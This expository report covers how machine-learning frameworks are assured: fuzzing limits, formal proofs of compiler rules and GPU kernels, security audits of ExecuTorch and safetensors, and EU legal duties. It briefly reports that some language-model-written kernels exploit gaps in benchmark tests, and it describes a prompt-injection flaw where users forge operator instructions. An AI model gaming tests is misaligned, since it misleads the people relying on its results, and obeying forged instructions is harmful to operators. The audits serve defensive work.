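A fuzzing run that finds no failures is evidence that failures are rare among the kinds of input it tried. FlashFuzz ran an average of about 343,000 valid inputs on each of 469 PyTorch operations, spending ten minutes on each operation. If someone chose that many inputs at random and none failed, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 114,000 such inputs would fail. A fuzzer's inputs aren't a random sample, so the figure is only a rough guide, but it would reassure most ordinary users.

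Fuzzing offers much less assurance against an attacker, who looks for the one input that fails. A single 32-bit argument has about 4.3 billion possible values, and fuzzers restrict their inputs to stay fast. By default, FlashFuzz keeps each tensor dimension below 16, so it could not have generated the input behind the transposed-convolution fault that GPU-Fuzz found, which involved a dimension of 40,000.

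Researchers can measure how much a fuzzer misses by running it on old versions with known faults. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Fuzzers* (Harzevili, Pham and Wang, 2023) collected 627 faults that users or developers had reported in PyTorch and TensorFlow. Of these, 257 were in operations that FreeFuzz or two similar tools, DeepREL and DocTer, could test. The three tools together missed 235, or 91%. When the researchers added a simple generator of extreme values and unusual data types, each tool found at least 12 more, so some of the missed faults were fairly easy to trigger.

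Later tools still miss most faults in torch.compile. Li and colleagues tried five testing techniques on a set of known faults that make the compiler produce wrong results, and together the techniques found 33.8% of them. The techniques found none of the faults that occur while torch.compile converts Python code into a graph of operations. Those faults are often triggered by Python features outside the numerical operations, and the techniques don't test those features.

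FreeFuzz and TitanFuzz found no crashes in PyTorch 2.6, while TransFuzz found 25. The comparison favours TransFuzz, because Zhang and colleagues based the list of functions on those where TransFuzz had already found faults. But it shows that a version of a framework can pass two well-known fuzzers and still have many crashes. They also wanted to include IvySyn, but could no longer run it because software it depended on had disappeared.

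The overlap between two searches can be used to estimate roughly how many faults remain. Biologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by checking how many animals from one catch turn up again in the next. On the TensorFlow operations that both tools could test, FlashFuzz found 25 crashes and TitanFuzz found 13, with only one in common. FlashFuzz therefore found one in 13 of TitanFuzz's crashes. If it finds the same share of all crashes, the total would be about 25 × 13 = 325. On a different set of operations, FlashFuzz found 16 crashes and another fuzzer, PathFinder, found five, with four in common. The same method gives a total of 16 × 5 / 4 = 20.

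The estimate of 325 is probably too high, because it depends on a single match and the two tools search in very different ways. PathFinder and FlashFuzz both concentrate on the C++ kernels, so they may find the same easy faults and miss the same difficult ones, which would make the estimate of 20 too low. A framework's maintainers would therefore learn more by adding a second fuzzer with a different search method than by running the first one for longer.

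## Proving parts of a framework correct

A fuzzer can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs. Researchers in formal verification argue that only a mathematical proof covers all of them, and that developers should therefore prove the most critical parts of a framework correct.

Tests can miss a fault even when they include an input that could trigger it. *LARK* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) describes a kernel of about 300 lines that multiplies two matrices. Its threads copy a block of each matrix into shared memory, multiply the blocks, and then copy the next two over them. A barrier instruction makes every thread wait until the others have finished reading. Without it, a thread could overwrite numbers that another still needs, an error called a data race. But on a particular GPU the threads may always finish reading in time, so a kernel without the barrier can pass every test there,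 even though the rules of NVIDIA's instruction set don't guarantee that order.

Language models now write GPU kernels faster than experts can review them, which strengthens the case for proof. *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (Browne, Lee and Salvi, 2026) cites evidence that some of these kernels exploit gaps in a benchmark's tests and then fail on other inputs.

### What a proof needs

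A proof starts from a formal specification, an exact mathematical statement of the correct output for every permitted input. For multiplying matrices A and B, the specification is that entry (i, j) of the result equals the sum of A[i, k] × B[k, j] over all k. The kernel may compute this sum by any method.

The proof also needs a model of the program to define how each instruction changes the machine's memory. Zhang and colleagues' tool, LARK, connects this model to the specification in one theorem: for every input, and every starting GPU state that contains that input, the kernel finishes without a fault and leaves the specified result in the output memory.

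Finally, something has to check the proof, because people and language models make mistakes in long proofs. Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs, passes every step to a small checking program. A wrong proof fails the check, so nobody has to trust the proof's author. An SMT solver, a constraint solver that handles logical formulas, needs less human help. It searches for values that make a formula false, and if it proves there are none, the formula is true. But SMT solvers are large programs, and a fault in one could make it accept a false formula.

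### One proof for all programs, or a check for each

Developers can prove a compiler's rule correct once, and the proof covers every program the compiler applies it to. The alternative is translation validation, in which a separate tool tries to prove that the compiled program is equivalent to the original. This also catches mistakes in the compiler's own code, and it still works after developers change the compiler. But the tool has to run again for every program and may not reach an answer. For torch.compile, it would have to run on each user's computer, because that is where the compiler generates the code.

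Alive2 is a leading tool of this kind for LLVM, the general-purpose compiler that Triton builds on. It uses an SMT solver, which can run out of time on long sequences of instructions. *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (2026) presents Trivet, a tool that has a language model write Lean proofs instead.

Translation validation is less developed for machine-learning compilers. *Verification of Compiler-to-Accelerator Mappings for Machine Learning Accelerators* (Gaonkar, He and colleagues, 2026) reviews the earlier work. One project validates the compiler for Halide, a language for image processing and machine learning, but relies on notes from the compiler. Another checks each step of a compiler for reconfigurable chips. Neither covers torch.compile or XLA. Browne and colleagues list a tool from the company Gimlet Labs that uses an SMT solver to compare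 PyTorch programs with Triton kernels.

### TensorRight and tensors of any shape

XLA, the compiler behind JAX, has an algebraic simplifier that replaces parts of a model's computation with equivalents that take less computation. XLA runs it routinely, so one wrong rule could affect many models. The developers test the rules but don't prove them correct, and they limit some rules to cases they are sure about. In a comment on one rule for convolutions, for example, they write that they chose not to consider the general case.

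Arora, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *TensorRight*, set out to prove such rules automatically for tensors with any number of dimensions and any size. Checking one number of dimensions isn't enough, as they show with a rule that claims these two procedures are equivalent:

- Keep the first half of the tensor along each dimension. Then set an element to zero if its index is at least 1 in every dimension.
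- Keep every second element along each dimension. Then set elements to zero in the same way.

For the list [5, 6, 7, 8], the first procedure gives [5, 6] and then [5, 0], while the second gives [5, 7] and then [5, 0]. The two always agree in one dimension. But each procedure reduces a 4 × 4 table to a 2 × 2 table and sets only the bottom-right corner to zero. The top-right corner comes from the second column in the first procedure and from the third column in the second, so the rule is false.

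TensorRight groups the dimensions that a rule treats alike, and each group can contain any number of dimensions. To cover every size, it represents a tensor as an unknown function from positions to values, which an SMT solver can analyze without a fixed size. TensorRight then calculates a limit for each group. If the solver proves the rule for every number of dimensions up to each group's limit, the rule holds for any number.

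### One rewrite from rule to proof

A simple rule in the paper merges two paddings. Adding l₁ zeros to the front of a tensor Y and then l₂ more should give the same result as adding l₁ + l₂ zeros at once, if neither number is negative. For Y = [7, 8], l₁ = 2 and l₂ = 1, both ways give [0, 0, 0, 7, 8].

To cover every tensor, TensorRight compares the results at an arbitrary position a. After two paddings, the element there is

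Y[a − l₁ − l₂] if a ≥ l₂ and a − l₂ ≥ l₁, and otherwise 0.

After a single padding, it is

Y[a − l₁ − l₂] if a ≥ l₁ + l₂, and otherwise 0.

The proof must show that these two expressions are equal for every tensor Y, every position a, and all l₁, l₂ ≥ 0. In one dimension, this is easy to confirm by hand. If a is at least l₁ + l₂, it is also at least l₂, because l₁ isn't negative, so both expressions give the same element of Y. If a is smaller than l₁ + l₂, both give 0.

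The condition on l₁ and l₂ is needed because TensorRight also allows negative padding, which removes elements. With l₁ = −1 and l₂ = 1, the list [7, 8] becomes [8] and then [0, 8], whereas padding once by l₁ + l₂ = 0 leaves it unchanged. If a developer forgot the condition, the solver could return a counterexample like this one.

With several dimensions, a, l₁ and l₂ each have one value per dimension, and a comparison such as a ≥ l₂ is true only if it holds in every dimension. Suppose the rule failed at some position in a five-dimensional tensor. The outcome there depends on two comparisons, a ≥ l₂ and a ≥ l₁ + l₂. Removing dimensions can't make a true comparison false, and it can't make a false one true as long as we keep one dimension in which it fails. We can therefore remove three of the five dimensions without changing either result, so the rule would also fail for a two-dimensional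 tensor. If the solver proves the rule for one and two dimensions, then the rule holds for any number of dimensions.

By the same reasoning, the limit for other rules is the number of different comparisons, plus one for every pair of different positions at which the rule reads the same tensor. The extra dimensions keep those positions distinct, since a single position can't hold two different values.

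### Results for XLA's rules

The simplifier had 175 rules. Arora and colleagues could express 121 of them in TensorRight's language and proved 115 correct, or 66% of all the rules. PET, the closest earlier tool, could express 18 and verified 16, but only for tensors of fixed size. TensorRight proved 108 of its 115 rules in less than a second each, and the slowest took 23 seconds.

TensorRight didn't show any of the rules to be false. Of the six it could express but not prove, three ran out of time and three needed facts about sums that TensorRight lacked. It couldn't express any of the 29 rules that depend on how a tensor is arranged in memory, such as those that reshape it. It also couldn't express nine of the ten rules that apply more advanced functions, such as logarithms and powers, to each element. Most rules with sums needed a hint from the user.

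The researchers had to rewrite the rules in TensorRight's own language, so their proofs apply to the rewritten rules and not directly to XLA's C++ code. If the C++ version of a rule omits a condition that the rewritten one includes, the proof won't reveal it. Translation validation would protect better against this, because it checks the compiler's output.

Proof can also help make a compiler faster. TensorRight proved a more general version of the convolution rule that XLA's developers had avoided thinking about. The general version would let the compiler simplify more programs.

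### Bolt and special-purpose chips

Compilers can also hand part of a model to an accelerator, a chip designed for a few operations. They do this with a mapping, which replaces a piece of the program with a short list of hardware commands. Gaonkar and colleagues built Bolt to prove that the commands compute the same result as the code they replace.

This is difficult because the commands hide most of the work. On the speech-recognition accelerator FlexASR, one command for a neural-network layer starts 27 loops inside the hardware, which also rearrange the data in its memory. Bolt's user therefore has to do part of the proof:

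1. The user rewrites the original code until its loops match the ones that do the arithmetic in the hardware. For the FlexASR layer, this took 29 rewriting steps.
2. For each pair of matching loops, the user states which tensor element corresponds to which place in the accelerator's memory.
3. Bolt combines the two programs into one, and an SMT solver checks that the stated correspondences hold throughout and that the outputs match.

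Gaonkar and colleagues tried to prove six mappings correct on two open-source accelerators. They proved four at the sizes of the real hardware. They proved the other two, including the FlexASR layer, only for scaled-down versions, because the full-size versions exceeded a six-hour time limit. Unlike TensorRight's proofs, each of these proofs holds only for the sizes the user entered.

Bolt also does not examine rounding. The user replaces ordinary multiplication with the accelerator's own version using a rule that Bolt accepts without proof. Bolt relies on a published model of the hardware, which few machine-learning accelerators have.

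### AI-written proofs for GPU kernels

Language models have greatly reduced the expert time needed for proofs about kernels. *ProofWright* (2025) tested kernels that a language model had written for the easiest level of KernelBench, a benchmark based on PyTorch operations. It proved 74% of them free of memory errors and data races, taking about three minutes per kernel. But it could prove that kernels matched PyTorch only for some of the kernels that process each element separately.

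Two studies from late 2026 went further and had language models write proofs in Lean. Browne and colleagues gave a model up to five rounds to produce a kernel and a proof, and used fixed programs to translate both the PyTorch code and the kernel into Lean. They used another tool, VerCors, to check that the kernel's threads accessed memory safely. The second study, LARK, works on lower-level code and on kernels from existing projects.

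| Study | What the proof covers | Kernels | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browne and colleagues | Same result as PyTorch in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic | 30 from KernelBench | 30 with Claude Opus 5, 18 with GPT-5.6 Terra |
| Browne and colleagues | Same result and thread safety | The same 30 | 22 with Claude Opus 5, 11 with GPT-5.6 Terra |
| Zhang and colleagues | Same result as PyTorch in exact arithmetic, and no data races | 12 single operations | 10 with GLM 5.3 |
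| Zhang and colleagues | The same | 5 combined operations | 5 with Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Zhang and colleagues | The same | 10 from existing projects | 9 with GLM 5.3 or Claude Opus 5.5 |

To check that LARK doesn't accept faulty code, its developers damaged copies of kernels it had verified, for example by removing a barrier or changing a plus to a minus. LARK rejected all 42 damaged copies. It rejected only one existing kernel, which came from llm.c, a small library for training language models, and contained a data race. The race was harmless because the kernel never used the value it might have read at the wrong moment.

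The result for the existing kernels is weaker than it looks, because the researchers changed the meaning of nine of the ten, for example by treating a 64-bit index as a 32-bit one. PyTorch's transposed-convolution fault came from this kind of difference, so a proof of the changed kernel could miss a real error in the original.

LARK's model also gives the GPU unlimited memory, so it can't detect a kernel that writes past the end of its array. Attackers can use such writes, which makes this a serious limitation for security. VerCors does check memory access, but it approved only 23 of Browne and colleagues' 30 kernels with either model. Some of the rejected attempts were safe, but VerCors needed more information about array sizes to approve them.

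The proofs also take a lot of computing. GLM 5.3 read an average of about 315 million tokens for each single-operation kernel it verified in PTX.

### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

TensorRight and LARK prove that two calculations agree in exact arithmetic, which has no rounding. LARK's method could therefore certify the earlier kernel that adds 4,096 ones in 16-bit arithmetic and returns 2,048. LARK's developers acknowledge this limit and leave rounding errors to ordinary tests.

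Browne and colleagues found two faults that exact arithmetic would miss. The first was in an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. Floating-point arithmetic has both a positive and a negative zero, and the kernel returned negative zero where PyTorch's specification required positive zero. The difference matters because dividing 1 by negative zero gives minus infinity instead of plus infinity. The language model corrected the kernel after the proof failed.

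The second fault involved NaN ("not a number"), the value a computer returns for an undefined result such as infinity minus infinity. A softmax kernel, which turns scores into probabilities, used a maximum function that ignores NaN, but the specification passes it on. Ignoring NaN could hide an earlier error in the calculation. GPT-5.6 Terra failed to fix the fault in five attempts, while Claude Opus 5 avoided it from the start.

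Even these proofs don't fully describe the hardware. Lean has no exact model of how a GPU computes exponentials, so Browne and colleagues treat the exponential as an unknown function that is the same in the kernel and in PyTorch. This assumption is reasonable if both run on the same GPU and use the same library, but a CPU and a GPU may round the result differently.

To match its specification exactly in floating-point arithmetic, a kernel has to add numbers in the same order, but fast GPU kernels split sums among threads, which changes the order. A proof that assumes exact arithmetic holds for any order, including one that causes a large rounding error. For fast kernels, developers need a proof that the error always stays below a stated limit. LARK doesn't provide one, and as the earlier calculation for 16-bit sums showed, a limit that covers the worst case may be too loose to be useful.

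XLA converted some steps from 16 to 32 bits, which sometimes made Claude's most likely token disappear. This conversion changes nothing in exact arithmetic, so it would have passed the kind of proof that TensorRight produces.

### Wrong specifications and unverified surroundings

A proof of correctness depends on an accurate specification. In LARK, a language model translates the PyTorch operation into Lean, and the developers test the translation but don't prove it correct. If the translation is wrong, LARK could reject a correct kernel or approve one with the same mistake. The risk is fairly small for matrix multiplication, which has a short and familiar definition. It is larger for operations with many options or special cases, where PyTorch's own code may be the only complete description of what should happen.

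A kernel proof also assumes that the rest of PyTorch has placed the right data in the right part of memory. None of these studies verified the C++ calls that lead to the kernel. If the dispatcher chooses the wrong kernel, the user gets a wrong answer even though the proof of that kernel remains valid. After the kernel's code leaves the framework, NVIDIA's closed-source driver may translate it for the GPU. LARK's developers checked their model of each instruction against a real GPU on random inputs, so even LARK's proof relies partly on testing.

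### Where proof is worth the cost

Critics can reasonably object that frameworks change too quickly for such proofs to be useful, since a proof about a kernel no longer applies once the kernel changes.

Supporters reply that developers should concentrate on small, stable parts that many programs share. A rule for merging two paddings stays true as long as the meaning of padding doesn't change, and TensorRight can recheck most such rules in under a second. This argument is convincing for compiler rules but less so for kernels, which engineers rewrite for each new generation of GPUs, although language models may make it practical to prove each new version correct. LARK's proofs can also be useful to people who don't trust its developers, since anyone can check a finished proof in Lean without repeating the demanding search for it.

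For now, proofs cover very little of any framework. The best result is for XLA, where they cover 66% of the rules in one part of the compiler. For PyTorch, the new kernels in the two studies from late 2026 carry out roughly 20 operations, a little over 1% of the 1,576 on FlashFuzz's list. If all 54 kernels verified in those studies were as long as LARK's 300-line example, they would total about 16,000 lines, less than 1% of PyTorch's 1.87 million. Even these figures overstate the coverage, because PyTorch ships none of the 54 kernels. However, matrix multiplication and attention account for most of the arithmetic in a language model, so a small number of proofs about the kernels PyTorch uses could cover a large share of the computation.

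## Independent audits, certification and legal duties

Few users of a framework can run a fuzzer on it or check a proof themselves. Security auditors, safety engineers and regulators therefore argue that trust should come from an outside body that examines the software, or from a company that is legally responsible for it. A carmaker, for example, needs evidence it can show the authorities before it sells a car whose brakes depend on a neural network.

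### What an outside assessor can attest

In a security audit, specialists examine one version of the code for an agreed number of weeks and report the faults they find. They don't declare the software safe. Trail of Bits warns in its audit reports that nobody should treat the findings as a complete list.

A certificate goes further than an audit, because the assessor confirms that a tool, a product or a company's processes meet a written standard. But outsiders often learn less from a certificate than from a published audit, which describes each fault and how the auditors found it, so other engineers can check the work. The assessment behind a certificate usually stays confidential, so users have to trust the assessor.

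### Nine weeks on ExecuTorch

ExecuTorch is the part of the PyTorch project that runs models on phones and small devices. The Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), which organises audits of open-source software, hired Trail of Bits to review it. OSTIF credits the security fund Alpha-Omega with helping to make the work possible. Three consultants spent a total of nine engineer-weeks on the review between 12 January and 11 February 2026. *PyTorch ExecuTorch Security Assessment* (Cygan, Vandevanter and Dahlgren, 2026) describes the results.

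The auditors mainly wanted to know whether a malicious model file could corrupt the device's memory or run an attacker's code. They traced data by hand from the file to where the program uses it, fuzzed the code that loads and runs models, and used static analysis tools, which search source code for suspicious patterns without running it.

One ready-made static analysis tool found a single fault, and two others found none in ExecuTorch's own code. The auditors found 26 more faults by writing five search rules based on similar ones they had already seen. Their fuzzer, which they describe as relatively simple, produced 23 of the report's 42 findings. ExecuTorch already had fuzz tests, so the audit shows how much a project's own testing can miss.

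The auditors returned for three days in late April to check the repairs.

| Severity | Findings | Resolved | Partly resolved | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Medium | 14 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Low | 19 | 16 | 1 | 2 |
| Undetermined | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

OSTIF (2026) reports that projects fixed all 50 findings of medium severity or above from its 2025 audits, and 80% of the 181 less serious ones.

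The remaining high-severity fault is in an old way of storing a model's constants, which can let a malicious file corrupt memory. ExecuTorch's developers switched the feature off in open-source builds but still used it in internal ones. They left one low-severity fault unfixed because its cause was in XNNPACK, a separate library that ExecuTorch uses for fast arithmetic. ExecuTorch's users still have that fault.

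### How a tensor's size became zero

One of the high-severity faults shows how a model file could get past a memory check. Before ExecuTorch runs a model, it calculates how many bytes each tensor needs and checks that the tensor fits in the memory reserved for it. The auditors made a file with a tensor of 2,097,152 × 2,097,152 × 1,048,576 elements. The number of elements is

2²¹ × 2²¹ × 2²⁰ = 2⁶².

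Each element takes 4 bytes, so the tensor's 2⁶² elements need 2⁶⁴ bytes. A 64-bit counter can only go up to 2⁶⁴ − 1 before it starts again from zero, so ExecuTorch calculated a size of 0 bytes.

The file reserved 64 bytes of memory and placed the tensor 16 bytes from the start. ExecuTorch checked whether the offset plus the tensor's size in bytes, 16 + 0, was at most 64, and accepted the tensor. It then ran an operation specified in the file that fills a tensor with a chosen number. This operation used the number of elements, which was still 2⁶², instead of the size in bytes. The first 12 numbers filled the remaining 48 bytes, and the thirteenth overwrote whatever came next in memory.

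The auditors' test program crashed. An attacker who chose the operation and the numbers carefully might instead have run code on the device by overwriting an address that the program later jumps to. ExecuTorch now checks each tensor's size for this kind of overflow when it loads a file.

Ordinary testing would probably not reveal this fault, because no real model has a tensor that large. Unchecked arithmetic was the most widespread problem the auditors found, occurring in ExecuTorch's core and in its code for several kinds of processor.

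### What the auditors left out

The auditors could not review all of ExecuTorch in nine weeks. They did not focus on the Python code that exports and compiles models. They did not examine in depth the parts for Apple, Qualcomm, MediaTek, Samsung and several other kinds of hardware, and they did not look at the code that connects ExecuTorch to Android and iOS. They searched the kernels for dangerous patterns but did not check every kernel for memory errors or correct results.

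The auditors found so many faults that they were convinced more high-severity ones remained. They advised developers not to load models from untrusted sources until ExecuTorch checked its input much more thoroughly. The project has since added a step that validates model files, but in April the auditors reviewed only the repairs and did not repeat the search. The newer version is worth installing because 37 of the 42 findings were completely fixed, but the audit is not grounds for trusting model files from unknown sources.

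### Twenty-five projects at four hours each

By contrast, Korczynski and Korczynski, of the security company Ada Logics, reviewed 25 popular open-source AI projects in late 2024 and early 2025, including Transformers, LangChain, Ray and llama.cpp. They spent only four hours reading each project's code. The ExecuTorch review took about 90 times as many hours, if an engineer-week is 40 hours.

The study gives more information about how the projects worked than about how safe their code was. Nineteen projects ran no static analysis for security. Two had fuzz tests, but neither ran them continuously. Sixteen had no published policy for reporting vulnerabilities. Twenty had dependencies with known vulnerabilities, although in a few projects most of these were in example code that users would probably not deploy. No project consistently had two maintainers approve a change before accepting it,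 which was the reviewers' standard for protection against malicious contributions.

Even this short search found ten vulnerabilities specific to AI applications. In one, a program combined messages from users and instructions from its operator into a single text, with markers to separate them. It didn't remove markers that a user included in a message, so an attacker could end the message early and add an instruction that appeared to come from the operator. Two others came from programs that downloaded data for a model without checking that it was the right data. None of the 25 projects verified a checksum, signature or provenance record for such downloads.

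The reviewers also added fuzzing to one project written in a language prone to memory errors. The fuzzing has since found nearly 50 bugs, at least ten of them relevant to security.

Thirteen of the 25 projects had received CVE numbers in the previous two years. The reviewers found no signs of earlier security work on the other 12, which supports the suspicion that projects without known vulnerabilities have often never been examined. The reviewers didn't say which projects had which vulnerabilities, so a user of Transformers, for instance, can't tell whether any of the ten vulnerabilities affected it.

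### Safetensors in 2023

An audit can cover much more of a small library than of a large one. The Safetensors library reads a file format of the same name, which stores a model's numbers without code that could run when someone opens the file. *EleutherAI, Hugging Face Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) describes a March 2023 review that took two consultants one week.

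They made ten findings, none of high severity, and rated the library's memory safety as strong. The library is written in Rust, a language that prevents most memory errors. ExecuTorch's core is written in C++, and its auditors recommended that the developers consider a memory-safe language for the next generation of ExecuTorch.

The most notable fault in safetensors was that it ignored extra data at the end of a file. An attacker could therefore create a single file that loaded as a harmless model when read as safetensors and as a backdoored model when read in the format of Keras, a machine-learning library. Safetensors now rejects such files.

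Hugging Face resolved nine of the ten findings, but not always by changing how the library behaved. It added a warning and a confirmation message to a conversion tool that could run malicious code from a PyTorch file. It resolved two other findings by improving the documentation. It also tried to forbid tensors with no elements, then allowed them again because PyTorch and other libraries produce models that contain them.

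In April 2026, safetensors joined the PyTorch Foundation, which also hosts PyTorch, vLLM and Ray (PyTorch Foundation, 2026). The audit covers the library as it was three years earlier.

### Have auditors examined the main frameworks?

No comparable public audit of the main PyTorch or TensorFlow code base appears to exist. The companies behind these frameworks may have commissioned private audits, but users can't check them. The Ada Logics review covered neither framework, and Stawinski and Khan attacked PyTorch's build machines without reviewing its numerical code.

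The size of machine-learning frameworks makes them hard to audit. A reviewer who read 200 lines an hour for 40 hours a week would need about four and a half years to read PyTorch's 1.87 million lines once. A realistic audit would have to concentrate on a few parts, such as the code that loads models or the most widely used kernels.

Several public ratings describe how a software project is run. TensorFlow, for example, has an entry in the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) best-practices programme, in which projects assess themselves. OpenSSF's *TensorFlow* page states that no set of practices can guarantee that software is free of vulnerabilities.

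OpenSSF also has an automatic scoring tool, Scorecard. In May it gave TensorFlow 7.3 overall but zero for code review, because only 2 of 30 changes showed an approval (OpenSSF Scorecard, 2026). The zero may be misleading, since Google develops much of TensorFlow in an internal repository and copies the changes to GitHub, and the tool may not detect reviews done at Google. A project can also get a high overall score and still have a dangerous kernel.

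### Certification where failure can kill

Engineers who build cars and aircraft have to justify the tools they use as well as the finished product. ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, grades safety requirements from A to D, with D the strictest. For each software tool, engineers consider whether a fault in it could put an error into the vehicle or hide one, and how likely they are to notice it. If they might well miss the error, they have to qualify the tool by collecting evidence that it is suitable for its job.

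Under ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, developers can justify their confidence in a software tool with a record of earlier use, an evaluation of how it was developed, systematic tests, or proof that its makers followed a safety standard. For the strictest safety grades, ISO 26262 favours tests and proof of following a safety standard over a record of earlier use, so PyTorch's large number of users would not be enough.

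A fault in the deep-learning compiler that prepares a car's pedestrian detector could make the detector miss people. Engineers might catch the fault by comparing the compiled detector with the original on many images, but they would have to test the exact configuration that runs in the car. The XLA fault that affected Claude appeared only with certain model configurations and batch sizes.

Aviation engineers use DO-330, which has five qualification levels for software tools. Level 1 is for a tool whose output becomes part of the most critical aircraft software, where a fault in the tool could directly cause an error. Its developers must build it almost as rigorously as the aircraft software itself. They must document its requirements, test each one, and show that the tests exercise all of its code. Level 5 is for a tool that can, at worst, fail to detect an error.

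This would be extremely expensive for a general framework. PyTorch has more than 1,500 operations, many with options that no car will use, and the makers would have to justify each one. PyTorch can also reserve memory and compile new code while it runs, which makes it hard to show in advance how long a calculation will take or how much memory it will need.

Engineers therefore prefer a small, frozen subset. They can train a model in PyTorch, export it, and run it in the vehicle with a much smaller program called an inference runtime. This program supports only the operations the model needs, with fixed tensor sizes. The vehicle never runs PyTorch, but the engineers still have to show that the exported model computes the same results as the one they tested.

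### Safety profiles and assessed runtimes

An ONNX working group is developing a safety-related profile, a restricted version of the format for uses such as aviation and cars. The group chooses a limited set of operations and defines each one precisely, including what should happen with unusual inputs. These definitions would also help people who write proofs about kernels. The profile is a specification, so someone still has to write a runtime that follows it and show that it does.

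The Khronos Group, an industry body that publishes standards for graphics processors, released Vulkan SC in 2022 for safety-critical systems. Programs that use it compile their GPU code before the device goes into service and can't compile more while the device is running. Assessors can therefore examine the exact code the device will run, which they can't do with torch.compile.

NVIDIA's inference runtime, TensorRT, has a safety mode for the company's vehicle computers that accepts only a restricted list of operations. In January 2025, NVIDIA announced that the inspection company TÜV SÜD had certified its engineering process for vehicle cybersecurity. It also said that DriveOS, its operating system for vehicles, would conform to grade D of the safety standard ISO 26262 once the certificate was issued. Neither the process certification nor the claim about DriveOS necessarily covers every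 library installed with DriveOS. A carmaker has to read the DriveOS certificate to find out which components, versions and chips it includes.

| What the assessor certifies | Example | What a buyer still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| A tool | A compiler that prepares models for a car | Whether the finished car is safe |
| A product | One version of a runtime on one chip | Whether the next version is equally safe |
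| A process | A company's procedures for secure development | Whether a particular release contains faults |

Safety certification also differs from security testing because safety engineers mostly ask how often something will fail by accident, while attackers deliberately create the conditions for failure. A safety assessment that considered only accidents could reasonably ignore a tensor with 2⁶² elements, since one would almost never occur by chance.

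### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act makes security a legal duty for most software and connected devices sold in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. The main requirements apply from 11 December 2027.

The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* reports that a manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of an exploited vulnerability and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available. For a severe incident, the final report is due within a month. These duties also cover products already on the market. A manufacturer that does not comply risks a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover,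 whichever is higher, according to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act's New Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements*.

From December 2027, manufacturers will also have to design products securely, assess the risks and handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. They will use the CE mark, the EU's general sign of conformity, to show that they comply. For most products, manufacturers can assess compliance themselves. Only some categories, such as firewalls, require an outside body to do it, and machine-learning libraries aren't among them. A CE mark on a product that contains PyTorch will therefore usually be the manufacturer's own claim, though national authorities can investigate it.

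The Act leaves out some of the most dangerous uses of machine learning because other EU rules cover them. Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements* lists exemptions for medical devices, motor vehicles and aviation products, although equipment such as car chargers can still be covered. Software that people use only through a web browser is not a product under the Act either, so a chatbot on a website can run on PyTorch without bringing PyTorch under these rules. But if a company sells an app that can't work without the company's servers, the software on those servers counts as part of the app.

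### Who is responsible for a free library?

When a product contains a free library, the company that sells the product under its own name bears the main duty. For example, a company might sell a doorbell camera that uses PyTorch's ExecuTorch library to recognise visitors. If attackers start exploiting a fault in ExecuTorch, the camera company must report it to the authorities within 24 hours and, under the rules that apply from December 2027, provide a fix, even though the fault is in PyTorch's code.

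The Act requires manufacturers to take proper care when they choose components, including free ones. If they discover a vulnerability in a component, they must tell its maintainers and share any fix they have written. This could help the frameworks considerably, since many companies with paid engineers depend on them.

The Act doesn't cover free and open-source software that nobody makes money from. A free download can still be commercial if, for example, the company behind it earns money from related services. The compliance company Sorena notes that donations alone don't make a project commercial, provided the project isn't trying to make a profit.

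Many important libraries belong to neither a volunteer nor a seller, so the Act has a separate category, called open-source software stewards, for organisations that provide long-term support for open-source software meant for commercial use. The PyTorch Foundation appears to fit this description. The European Union's *Article 24 Obligations of open-source software stewards* (2024) requires stewards to adopt and document a cybersecurity policy that encourages secure development and effective handling of vulnerabilities. Stewards will also have limited reporting duties from 11 December 2027, but they don't have to apply for a CE mark and are exempt from fines.

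NVIDIA, by contrast, probably has a manufacturer's duties for cuBLAS and cuDNN. Both are free to download, but NVIDIA sells the processors they run on, and the exemption for open-source software can't apply to them because they are closed-source. If NVIDIA does have these duties, it is responsible for code that outsiders can't audit.

The European Commission published guidance on these questions on 27 July 2026, which Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) summarises for manufacturers. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission publishes final Cyber Resilience Act implementation guidance*, the guidance isn't legally binding but will probably influence how national authorities enforce the Act. The exact line between a steward and a manufacturer may remain uncertain until those authorities or the courts decide some cases.

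### Software bills of materials

A manufacturer can't respond to a fault in PyTorch if it doesn't know its product contains PyTorch. The Act therefore requires a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the components in a product. When somebody reports a vulnerability, the manufacturer can search the list for the affected library and version.

The list has to include at least the top-level dependencies. For the doorbell camera, it might include ExecuTorch but not XNNPACK, the library inside ExecuTorch where the auditors found the fault that nobody fixed. A manufacturer that listed only the top-level dependencies could miss a warning about XNNPACK. Listing every component would be wiser, but this is difficult for frameworks that include copies of other projects' code, as PyTorch did with NNPACK.

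A bill of materials can also be inaccurate if its source data is wrong. PyPI doesn't check the uploader's list of dependencies against the list in the wheel, so a tool that relies on the uploader's list could leave out a component that pip installed.

Manufacturers don't have to publish their lists, though authorities can ask for them. A buyer may therefore have no way to check which version of a framework a product contains.

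### The cybersecurity duty in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants, to withstand attempts to change their behaviour or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The Act also mentions attacks on training data or pre-trained components, and attacks that use specially designed inputs. A vulnerability in the framework is relevant to this cybersecurity requirement if an attacker could use it to alter the system's results.

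Amendments adopted in 2026 postponed this duty. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

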